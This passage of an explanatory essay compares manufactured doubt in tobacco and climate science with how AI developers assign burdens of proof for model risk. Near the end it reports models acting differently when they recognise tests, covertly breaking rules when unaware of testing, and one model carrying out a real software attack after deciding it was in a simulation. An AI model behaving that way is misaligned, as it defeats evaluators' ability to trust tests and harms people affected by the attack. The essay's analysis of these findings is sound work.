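Later evidence did support the conclusion. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *The Health Effects of Passive Smoking*, brought together 16 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of other studies, covering 25 diseases and health problems. Passive smoking significantly raised the risk of 11 and had no significant link with eight. The effects are modest for any one person. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, considered the evidence of a lung cancer risk conclusive but estimated that the risk was equivalent to smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day.

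The companies lost the larger case in August 2006, when Judge Gladys Kessler of the federal court in Washington ruled that they had violated the racketeering law by conspiring to deceive the public about the effects of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the dangers of second-hand smoke. An appeals court upheld the core of her judgment in 2009. Kessler compared what the companies told the public with what their own files showed they knew, so she did not have to show that every criticism they sponsored was bad science. Readers of scientific journals do not normally have that evidence.

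### From a two-sided proposal to a one-sided review

In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin proposed a "red team" exercise for climate science in the *Wall Street Journal*. He had been chief scientist of the oil company BP and had served in President Obama's Energy Department. Under his proposal, one group of scientists would write a critique of an official climate assessment, a "blue team" would rebut it, and the two would exchange replies until they had little left to add. A commission would moderate and hold hearings. Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, took up the idea, but the White House stopped it before any review began.

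Koonin got another chance in 2025, but without a blue team. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, chose him for a Climate Working Group with the atmospheric scientists John Christy and Roy Spencer, the climatologist Judith Curry and the economist Ross McKitrick. In a foreword that Curry (2025) reproduced on her website, Wright called them "a diverse team of independent experts", but all five had a record of arguing that mainstream accounts exaggerate the danger. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), Wright picked the group shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular report on climate change. The group therefore had no official assessment team to argue with.

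The Department of Energy published the group's 141-page report on July 29, 2025, after less than five months of work. According to the department's *Climate* page, the group found no support in American historical data for claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts had become more frequent or intense. It also concluded that warming caused by carbon dioxide appeared to do less economic damage than commonly believed, that aggressive policies to limit warming could do more harm than good, and that American policy would have an undetectably small direct effect on the global climate.

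The EPA immediately used the Energy Department report, citing it at least 16 times in its July 2025 proposal to repeal the "endangerment finding." That 2009 finding, which determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, gave the EPA the authority to regulate them.

### What the critics found

More than 85 climate scientists organised a reply of over 400 pages within the 30-day comment period. *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) summarises it. The most instructive examples are accurate statements that answer the wrong question.

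The working group emphasised that the number of hurricanes striking the United States shows no trend. Dessler and Kopp agree, and add that scientists had not expected one. Hurricanes have become more intense, strengthen faster, bring more rain and cause worse coastal flooding. To argue that climate models predict too much warming, the group pointed to the Corn Belt, which covers less than 1% of the planet and where changes in land use and natural variation have largely offset recent warming. According to Dessler and Kopp's reply, models are as likely to predict too little warming as too much in a given area of the Northern Hemisphere. The group also wrote, without doing a statistical analysis, that there was no obvious acceleration in sea-level rise. Dessler and Kopp put the global rate at 0.08 inches a year in 1992 and 0.18 in 2024.

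Nearly 11% of the citations in the working group's report were to its own members' work, compared with an average of 2.4% in the comparable volume from the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This is weaker evidence than the examples, since any small group of specialists will tend to cite itself.

The reply has weaknesses too. Dessler and Kopp admit that the team must have made errors in the rush, but their claim that the faults they found are "the tip of the iceberg" is a guess. The website Carbon Brief separately collected comments on the report from individual scientists, and Curry responded to those in Climate Etc.'s *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025). She found several of them useful, but wrote that nearly all carried the label "misleading" and that the factual errors were mostly misspelt names and faulty citations. Even if she is right, this is a weak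 defence, because a report can mislead by what it selects even when every sentence in it is true.

The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, carried out their own assessment, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025). Their committee concluded that the 2009 finding "was accurate, has stood the test of time" and now had stronger evidence behind it. It called the evidence of harm to Americans "beyond scientific dispute". Waldman (2026), in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, reported that eight of the Energy Department's own reviewers had also criticised a draft of the department's climate report, calling parts of it misleading, unjustified or possibly biased. McKitrick told Waldman that the group went through all the reviewers' comments and revised the draft. But Travis Fisher, the adviser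 who organised the work, had written to the group that it was his "hunch that most comments will be rejected".

### The emails and the repeal

Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The 1972 law requires groups that advise the government to work largely in public and to have a fair balance of viewpoints. The government argued that the five had merely exchanged information with officials. Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, rejected this argument in September because the report plainly contained policy advice. On January 30, 2026, he entered a judgment that the group had been subject to the act, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He dismissed the claims against the EPA because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone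 outside the Energy Department had broken the act.

The emails the government had to disclose are better evidence of the report's purpose than the report itself. In April 2025 Spencer told his colleagues that he hoped their work would provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt" about the document behind the 2009 finding to call the decision into question. Fisher told the group that the EPA had agreed to wait for their work and include it in the new rule, and he sent them the relevant parts of the Clean Air Act. A letter from Democratic senators, which Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, quotes another message in which Fisher wrote that "the EPA team asked that the document be DOE-branded".

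McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, writes that the group's members demanded and received complete editorial independence, never met the EPA staff who were working on the repeal, and asked for separate publication so that people would not confuse the two projects. All of that may be true, since Fisher acted as the go-between. But the members did not need to meet the EPA staff to know what the report was for, and Spencer's email shows that he, at least, knew. McKitrick also has a fair complaint about his critics. A newsletter from the campaigning website DeSmog quoted a lurid email in which he wanted to hold readers' faces in something until they stopped struggling. McKitrick says the newsletter left out that he meant 12 pages of extracts from the IPCC.

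The EPA repealed the endangerment finding on February 12, 2026, but did not use the group's science. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, found that the final rule rested on legal arguments, chiefly that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects. The agency wrote in a footnote that it would not rely on the working group or its report, given the concerns commenters had raised, but those concerns did not stop the repeal.

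States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington, and on July 29, 2026, many of them asked it to pause the case for 30 days. In mid-August, the court had not yet set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a website hostile to climate regulation. The EPA had argued, among other things, that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, quotes the challengers' complaint that the agency first based this argument on the working group's draft and then replaced it with an analysis it had never shown the public. The group never issued a final version of its report. McKitrick writes that conditions imposed by the court prevent the members from publishing one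 or replying jointly to the comments.

### Does the tobacco comparison hold?

On the website for their review, Dessler and Kopp accuse the Energy Department of using the tobacco industry's tactics to create artificial doubt. Much of the method matches. Wright chose people from one side of the debate, they relied on unrepresentative slices of the data, and officials described the product as balance. Spencer's phrase also fits the tactic of demanding too much proof. Reasonable doubt is the standard for acquitting someone of a crime, whereas the Clean Air Act's test is whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. A regulator can meet that standard despite considerable uncertainty.

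The difference is what the people involved believed. Kessler found that the cigarette companies had publicly denied things they privately knew to be true. Nothing in the released emails suggests that the five authors privately accepted the mainstream view, and they had been publishing their doubts for years. Climate scientists who strongly oppose the group noted on their blog, RealClimate (2026), that the emails show Spencer disdaining some of the arguments of William Happer, another prominent sceptic. People who only wanted to produce doubt would have had little reason to be choosy about arguments. The authors also published a draft for criticism, and The Japan Times (2025) quoted Koonin welcoming the scientists' reply as the kind of discussion he had hoped for.

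Sincere experts can also be used to manufacture doubt. The Council for Tobacco Research did so while funding scientists who thought smoking was deadly. In the climate case, officials manufactured most of the doubt. They picked the members, removed the usual assessors and used a draft in a proposed rule before anyone outside the government could respond to it. The authors are responsible for the selective evidence, and Spencer is also responsible for writing with the repeal in mind.

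### Signs of honest dissent

No single sign settles whether a dissent is honest, because a campaign can use sincere people, and people with a stake in the outcome can be right. Readers usually look for financial interest, and Barnes and Bero's results justify the habit, but it works only if authors disclose their interests. Lee's 1992 book on passive smoking did not disclose that he consulted for the tobacco industry, as Law pointed out in a review, whereas Lee (1998), *Passive smoking and lung cancer*, carried a note saying so. Anyone who dismissed the complaint about the EPA's confidence interval because of who paid for it would have been wrong, since the complaint was sound.

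A more revealing test is whether a critic's doubts run in both directions. In *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986), Peto and Doll observed that bias in studies of passive smoking could make the risk look either too large or too small, but that Lee and his colleagues had mentioned only the kinds that would make it look too large. An honest critic looking for errors should find some that hurt their own case. The Climate Working Group does poorly on this test. It noted in its report that the recent rapid warming might be connected with a fall in how much sunlight the Earth reflects. As Dessler and Kopp point out, one possible cause of that fall would mean that the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide, yet the group ignored this when it argued that the models were too sensitive.

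Readers can also check a critic's conclusion against the critic's numbers. Lee's group concluded that any effect of passive smoking on the major smoking-related diseases was "at most small, and may not exist at all". But Peto and Doll report that when the group pooled every published study of lung cancer, it found an increase of about 30%, which is within Peto and Doll's own range of 20% to 50%. In *Passive smoking*, Lee (1986) protested that his critics had described only part of his study and that his conclusion came from all the available evidence. He could reasonably argue that errors in the studies had produced the 30%, but a reader who saw only his conclusion would not have known how close the two sides' estimates were.

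An honest dissenter also claims no more than the data allow. Geoffrey Kabat, an epidemiologist who has long doubted parts of the case against passive smoking, recalled in Quillette (2023) that an early study of his found no clear link with lung cancer. He and his colleagues drew no conclusion because they had too few cases to detect a small effect. In 2003 he and James Enstrom published a much larger study in the *BMJ* and disclosed that tobacco money had partly funded it. They wrote that their results did not support a causal link but did not rule out a small effect. Critics replied that almost everyone had breathed other people's smoke in the 1960s, including most of the "unexposed" group. This is a serious flaw because it makes a real effect harder to detect. But Enstrom and Kabat had made a limited claim and shown how they reached it, which allowed others to find the flaw. An editorial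 in the same issue, *Effect of passive smoking on health*, still described the health effects as "under dispute", so people who thought so were not necessarily working for the industry.

Standards of proof deserve the same scrutiny, whichever side changes them. The EPA relaxed its confidence interval after seeing data that pointed to danger, and the cigarette companies demanded stronger proof whenever new data arrived. Both would have been easier to trust if someone else had set the standard beforehand. Koonin's 2017 plan included a commission that could have done this, and a blue team to point out that the Corn Belt is a very small part of the world. A group told to argue for less danger can expose real mistakes, as the tobacco industry's lawyers did in Osteen's court, but whoever commissions it has to let the other side answer before acting on what it writes.

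## Who has to prove what, and how does that change the result?

Raising doubt about how dangerous something is can lead to more restriction or less, depending on what happens when the evidence is unclear. A critic who makes the evidence look weaker helps a product's maker if the product stays on sale until somebody proves it harmful, but hurts the maker if the maker has to prove it safe before selling it.

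Doubt helped the cigarette companies because nobody had to prove that smoking was safe. In 2009 Congress reversed the burden of proof for new tobacco products. A company must now show the Food and Drug Administration that allowing a new product would be appropriate for protecting public health, unless the product closely resembles an older one. Creating doubt would be a poor strategy under that rule, because an application fails if it leaves the matter in doubt. But Congress exempted products already on sale, which included most of the cigarettes people smoked.

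Team B argued as if the official analysts carried the burden of proof, though no law set one for estimates of Soviet power. When it insisted that the odds of a Soviet breakthrough in submarine detection were "not zero", it left the analysts to prove that no breakthrough would come, which was impossible. Officials who feared a Soviet attack far more than wasted money had some reason to accept putting the burden on the analysts.

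The burden of proof explains which way doubt pushed the result in each case, but it explains much less about why the errors ran so consistently in one direction. Team B's forecast of 500 Backfire bombers was wrong regardless of who had the burden of proof. The cigarette companies would still have been dishonest under a different burden, though their campaign would have been less useful to them.

### When to restrict

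A decision-maker can work out how much evidence of danger to require by comparing the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Restricting the model is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost of restricting is (1 − *p*) × F. Permitting it is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost of permitting is *p* × M. Restricting is cheaper when

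*p* > F / (F + M).

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the decision-maker restricts the model only when it is more likely dangerous than safe. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

This simplifies the choice by treating restriction as a single option, when a developer can do anything from filtering a few kinds of request to stopping work on the model. Each restriction has its own F, so a developer might sensibly add a filter with a low F even when the probability of danger is too low to justify a pause.

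### An invented example

Suppose 5% of models of a certain kind are dangerous. Out of 2,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 1,900 are safe. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 3% of the safe ones, so it flags 90 dangerous models and 57 safe ones. If it flags a new model of this kind, the probability that the model is dangerous is 90 out of 147, or 61%.

A challenger then shows that the test actually flags 9% of safe models, perhaps because it counts harmless textbook answers as dangerous. False alarms rise from 57 to 171, and the probability falls to 90 out of 261, or 34%. A decision-maker using the 50% threshold would now permit the model, but one using the 1% threshold would still restrict it.

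Now suppose that testers use a different test and the model gets a clean result. At first they believe that 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones get a clean result, or 10 dangerous models and 1,710 safe ones. The probability that the model is dangerous is then 0.6%. This time the challenger shows that 40% of dangerous models get a clean result, perhaps because the testers' poor instructions kept them from seeing what the models could do. The probability rises to 40 out of 1,750, or 2.3%.

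| Result | Probability of danger before the challenge | After the challenge | Verdict at a 50% threshold | Verdict at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 61% | 34% | Changes from restrict to permit | Restrict both times |
| Model comes out clean | 0.6% | 2.3% | Permit both times | Changes from permit to restrict |

The two challengers did equally good work. Each found that a test was worse than people thought, but the threshold determined whether anyone needed to act on that finding.

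Suppose a challenger goes further and shows that a test is worthless because safe and dangerous models get the same results. The probability of danger returns to its starting point of 5%, so the decision-maker permits the model at a 50% threshold and restricts it at a 1% threshold. A team arguing for less danger therefore cannot win at the 1% threshold just by discrediting the evidence of danger, since that can only bring the probability back to 5%. It needs evidence of safety strong enough that a clean result is more than about five times as common among safe models as among dangerous ones. The earlier challenge lowered this ratio from nine to 2.25.

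At the 50% threshold, people who warn of danger have the harder task. To meet it, a flag has to be more than 19 times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. The flag was 30 times as common before the challenge and ten times as common afterwards, so it no longer met the threshold.

The starting probability matters as much as the threshold. If only 0.5% of such models were dangerous, a decision-maker with a 1% threshold would permit a model without evidence either way, and the burden of proof would fall on whoever thought it dangerous. Someone who says AI developers should carry the burden is therefore making a claim about how common dangerous models are, as well as how bad they would be.

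### Burden, standard and evidence

People often use "burden of proof" for three rules that lawyers keep separate. Besides the burden of proof itself, there is the standard of proof, which sets how convinced the decision-maker must be, and the burden of producing evidence, which determines who must find it.

In an English murder trial, the prosecution carries the burden of proof and has to meet a very high standard. If the defendant claims self-defence, the defence must first point to some evidence of it, and only then does the prosecution have to disprove the claim. In a civil court, the person who sues also carries the burden, but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

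One of these rules can change while the others stay the same. When the EPA switched to a 90% confidence interval for second-hand smoke, it loosened its standard of proof but left the burden of proof unchanged. A rising standard gave the cigarette companies the same delay that a change in the burden might have.

For AI, the burden of producing evidence may matter most, because developers hold nearly all the evidence about their own models. If critics have to prove danger and also find the evidence themselves, they will usually fail even when they are right. A government could require developers to run the tests and hand over the results, while still leaving critics or regulators to prove danger.

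### Can evidence settle the threshold?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in a 1953 paper, "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments", that scientists have to make value judgments as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence that a drug was free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

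Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to live with it. This fits the rule above, in which testers supply *p* and somebody else supplies F and M. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 61% has still accepted that 61% is the right figure.

Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's argument in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000) by looking at what happens before anyone reports a probability. One of her examples is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists read the same slides of rat liver three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and calling them all cancerous would risk overstating the danger, while calling them all benign would risk understating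 it.

AI testers face the same kind of choice when a model writes an attack program that almost works, or gives biological advice that an expert would find useful but a novice might not. Anthropic has acknowledged that its judgements about automated research were becoming more subjective, which suggests that such cases are getting more common. Testers can't avoid these choices by reporting only the numbers, because they have to decide how to count such cases to produce the numbers.

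In her later work, Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist asks for but may not replace evidence. A tester can reasonably demand more proof that a model is safe because an engineered pandemic would be terrible. The tester can't reasonably score an ambiguous result as safe because the launch is next week, or as dangerous because the company should be more worried. Reviewers could ask testers to publish how they scored borderline cases and how much the result would change if those cases were scored the other way. That would also help a cautious decision-maker avoid counting the tester's caution twice.

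### When precaution forbids every option

Many people would go further than a 1% threshold and restrict anything that might cause a catastrophe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objected to this in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which says regulators should act against any possible harm even without proof, forbids everything, because restriction can cause harm too. For example, some patients will die if regulators hold back a new medicine until they are sure of it, but its side effects may kill others if they approve it early. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest.

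AI developers make this kind of argument when they explain why they don't promise to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), adds that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

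These are real downsides of restriction and belong in F, but the company claiming them makes money by not stopping, so its claims deserve the same scrutiny as claims about a model's danger. Once somebody has estimated these downsides, the decision rule gives an answer where the precautionary principle does not. If the harm from a pause, including the harm that less careful rivals might do, were a tenth of the harm from a missed danger, the threshold would be about 9%. That is well above 1%, but a developer would still have a lot to prove. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators count the downsides of acting on it.

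The objection is weakest where restriction is cheap. Nobody hands the lead to a rival by adding a filter for questions about nerve gas.

### "We can't rule it out"

Two developers added safeguards in 2025 without concluding that their models needed them. Anthropic did so first, when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22. The company required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

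Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to testing whether each new model was far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic could not "make the required showing", it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone at Anthropic who thought a model was safe under ordinary protections.

Anthropic had cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. For Opus 4, it wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model required ASL-3, but was applying the standard anyway and might remove it if further tests showed it wasn't needed. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *Time* that "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out", as quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*. He said Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was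 risky.

If this was a false alarm, the burden of acting on it was fairly small. Anthropic installed classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. They needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, some of which slow the flow of data out of its systems so that a thief could not quickly copy the model. The company said that acting early also let it practise before the protections became essential. With so small a burden, even a small chance that the model was dangerous would justify the decision.

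But a developer that carries the burden of proof may also set the standard it has to meet. On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting models against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal one. Anthropic reasoned that a biological weapon was more likely to come from many people tricking a model into giving dangerous help than from one person stealing it. That may be right, but it is awkward for a company to relax a requirement a week before it has to meet it. The burden of proof did not prevent this, because it determines who must prove a claim but not what the claim is.

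OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level.

Anthropic and OpenAI used "we can't rule it out" differently from Team B's similar phrase, "not zero". Team B turned a possibility into a forecast, whereas the companies left their estimates of the models' abilities uncertain and took a reversible precaution that fell well short of withholding anything. Since both already had the safeguards ready, the burden of proof demanded little of them, and there is no evidence from 2025 of what either would have done without those safeguards. OpenAI's pause on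 parts of its work with Astra in August 2026 is a better test, although it lasted only weeks.

### Where the burden lies now

Anthropic has since moved the burden of proof. According to GovAI, the company used to promise that it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, Anthropic says that a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. But it presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry, and says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following it.

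Anthropic does commit itself in two situations. If it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work until it has a strong argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of its own, it will match their protections or wait until it can. Both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic will rarely have. Without that evidence neither promise applies, so uncertainty about competitors now allows Anthropic to proceed.

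The company has also changed how it decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold. In 2025 it would treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. It now considers the threshold crossed if it "determines" that its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress in a way that looks set to accelerate. (The policy requires only that AI's role in the doubling be "plausible", a much lower standard.) This change can affect the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under the 2025 rule, the company would have had to treat the threshold as crossed unless it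 could rule that out.

On November 10 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a financial filing in which the company bases this on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, it had published a report saying that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model, while the determination concerns where the company is heading. Later that month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary. He places the burden of proof on those who think AI is too dangerous to develop at all. He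 believes that people can build it safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to making developers prove safety. Signing is voluntary. Companies that accept its safety and security chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks, meaning its large-scale risks to the public, are acceptable. They have to leave a margin for errors in their own assessment and send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their conclusion and describes the conditions under which it would no longer hold. So the developer carries the burden of proof and has to produce the evidence, but it also sets most of the standard, because it defines the levels of risk it will accept.

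California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to produce evidence about catastrophic risk but doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the state's attorney general thinks a company has broken these rules, the state has the burden of proving it, and the fine can reach $1 million for each violation.

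The law indirectly affects promises like Anthropic's. A developer that promises in its framework to prove safety before release must keep that promise, but it can remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies that expect to want a way out may prefer not to make the promise at all. GovAI, commenting on Anthropic's rewrite, thought it better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to leave in place a commitment it won't follow.

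### Safety cases or risk reports?

The people who design these rules also disagree about what a developer should have to write. Advocates of safety cases like them largely because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues argue that it belongs there because the developer knows far more about its systems than a regulator does. Nobody yet knows which precautions work, so a rulebook could lock in the wrong ones. A safety case lets the developer choose its methods but requires it to explain why they are enough. Test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer must also explain why they show that the system is safe.

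Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases work in the industries that already use them, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say that safety cases create false confidence. The standard of proof can also be very hard to meet. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people as unacceptable. No existing test of an AI model could come close to showing that the risk is below that level.

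Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would rather have developers publish risk reports than safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he doubts that companies will write safety cases that hold up against the dangers he worries about most, such as a model that deceives its developers. He also worries that writing a safety case makes researchers less likely to look for evidence of danger, because their task is to argue that the model is safe, the company will probably release it whether or not they succeed, and their managers want the company to look good. In a risk report, the same people would set out the strongest arguments on both sides, and outsiders with no stake in the company would check for anything they had left out.

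Greenblatt fairly states the main objection to his proposal. If the evidence is thin and the companies control it, a risk report may conclude that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. A failed safety case, by contrast, would conclude that the company can't show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but he thinks a poor safety case won't be enough to make anyone stop a company, while concrete evidence of danger might. He wants developers to say openly when they can no longer make a convincing case for safety, and perhaps to include an attempted safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

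Safety engineers have replied that he is attacking a bad version of their method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) agree that a safety case written at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that approves what the company has already decided to do. They argue that a proper safety case starts with the first design decisions and gathers evidence of hazards throughout a system's life. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices at every stage, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected "risk cases", which reformers had proposed as a replacement for safety cases.

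The history behind that proposal supports Greenblatt more than they allow. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. He proposed the name "risk case" to make engineers start from the dangers. Feakins and colleagues could fairly say that the Nimrod's safety case was badly done. But Greenblatt claims that people who have to argue for safety on behalf of an organisation that has already made up its mind will tend to do it badly.

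Starting earlier would help with oversights but do less about motive, since a company that intends to release its model has the same reason to avoid bad news in the first month as in the last. The motive changes when somebody has the power to say no. Nuclear regulators can refuse a licence if a safety case doesn't convince them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The company's board and an independent trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers pose. A burden of proof means little when the person who bears it also judges whether they have met it, and this difference in who decides is much bigger than the difference between the two kinds of document.

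In practice the two have begun to merge. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the chapter on misaligned models, which are models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, reads like a safety case. Its eight numbered claims all support the conclusion that the risk is low. They include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. A section on limitations near the end gives four caveats, including that the models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Anthropic's policy also commits it to investigating "the case for risk", but the report presents that case only as caveats, so it is not quite what Greenblatt asked for.

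## Are AI developers' risk findings more likely to be too low or too high?

When Moynihan defended Team B, he argued that challengers should push against whichever way the estimators had been leaning. An assessor leans if their errors tend to fall on the same side. Suppose a developer's estimates of danger are usually 10 points too low. A challenge team that raises them by 15 points overshoots but still leaves them closer to the truth, and it makes them worse only if it raises them by more than 20. If the estimates had no lean, a steady push in either direction would make them worse, and if they already leaned high, a push for more danger would add to the error, as it did in 1976. So whoever sets up a challenge team needs at least a rough idea of the current lean.

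Nobody can tell from a single finding whether a developer is biased toward rating risk too low or too high, because a "low" rating may be correct. The bias can also differ between two claims in the same document. A model sells best if it has powerful abilities and safeguards that keep them in check, and OpenAI concluded that Astra has both. A developer therefore has a motive to exaggerate what its models can do and to understate the risk that remains. But if its own rules impose a burden on models with a dangerous ability, such as a delay or stricter security, it also has a motive to understate that ability.

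### Why findings might be too low

According to METR, developers typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of a model's training to its planned release. By contrast, a careful trial of whether AI helps people do laboratory work took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new leading models during the eight weeks participants spent in the laboratory. A short schedule by itself only limits the evidence, but the developer then decides how to interpret that evidence.

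A developer under pressure can also change what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The company narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic now says that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The old wording was vague, and the company may have had good reasons to tighten it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) expects developers to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act on an obviously risky model even if it technically falls short of the threshold,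 so he doesn't think the rewriting always favours release.

Testers can also fail to draw out everything a model can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave 57 people without biology training eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices were not using the models' full ability. A developer that relied on such testers would underestimate how much a model could help a more skilled user.

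Some models can tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and ordinary use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for human readers. This matters most for tests of behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models covertly broke rules less often when they recognised a test, and more often when the researchers made them less aware of it. When a test finds no misbehaviour, that may therefore be partly because the model recognised the test.

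A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. A letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which its model Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment was real. The model then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation" and went ahead, although the environment was real.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Developers used to rely on written biology tests to rule out danger, because a model that knew less than an expert was unlikely to help anyone much. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, so such tests could no longer rule out danger. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases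 in models' capabilities", according to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). When tests stop working, developers rely on judgement, often that of their own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its February finding on automated research.

### What changed between February and August 2026

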